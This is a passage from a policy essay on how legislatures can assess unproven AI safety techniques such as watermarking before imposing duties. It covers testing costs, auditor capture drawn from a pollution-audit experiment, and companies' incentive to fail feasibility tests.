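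Some process rules depend on technology that may not work. Casper and colleagues include the labelling of AI-made content, with watermarks among the methods, in their list of process rules that need not wait for evidence. A developer can document its risks without any new technology, but a labelling duty achieves little if the label disappears when somebody rewords the text. Besides separating process rules from substantive ones, a legislature should therefore ask whether a rule depends on an unproven tool. If it does, the lack of evidence is a good reason to require testing at once and delay the full duty until the results arrive.

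How long a delay is worth accepting depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that a duty would waste £50 million if the technique failed, that the chance of failure is 30%, and that an assessment would catch 80% of such failures. On average, the assessment would save

0.3 × 0.8 × £50 million = £12 million.

If the assessment costs £3 million and takes nine months, delaying the duty makes sense only if this does less than £9 million of harm, or £1 million a month. That limit should be lower if the assessor might also reject a technique that works. But companies usually get a year or two to prepare for a new duty, and an assessment done during that time need not delay the duty.

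### Capture, cost and the incentive to fail

An assessor may come to depend on the companies it examines, especially if they pay it or control its access. There is good evidence that payment matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

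The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Measuring smoke is also simpler than attacking a watermark. The experiment still gives a legislature good reason to reject New Jersey's practice of letting the applicant propose the laboratory. Random assignment is harder in AI because few teams can do the work, but an audit office could keep a list of qualified teams, choose one at random, and pay it directly.

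Findings also go out of date, and retests cost money. No legislature could afford a full trial for every technical phrase in its bills. It could reasonably reserve trials for duties that are expensive or intrusive and would be pointless if the technique failed. For other duties, a short review of published evidence by a body such as POST would be enough. Even a short review can disprove a claim of impossibility if it finds a working product.

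Supporters of technology-forcing laws raise the hardest objection to answer, which is that companies may prefer to fail a test if failing suspends a duty. Ford and General Motors had to keep working on catalysts in the early 1970s because the law set a date and they could not count on a delay. If the duty had applied only once the technology was certified as feasible, they could have waited.

The model provision reduces this incentive in two ways. Companies must use the best tested technique even if it fails the full standard, and a technique from any source can trigger the full duty, so a company that fails is not protected if a rival or a university laboratory succeeds. The second rule could recreate the problem New Jersey had in 2002, when opponents had a reason to keep the first working product off the market. The risk is smaller if the assessor can test unreleased prototypes and if a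 technique can pass only at a price smaller firms can afford. If a harm is serious enough to justify the risk of shutting products down, a legislature may still prefer to set a fixed deadline and use the assessment only to decide whether a company deserves more time.
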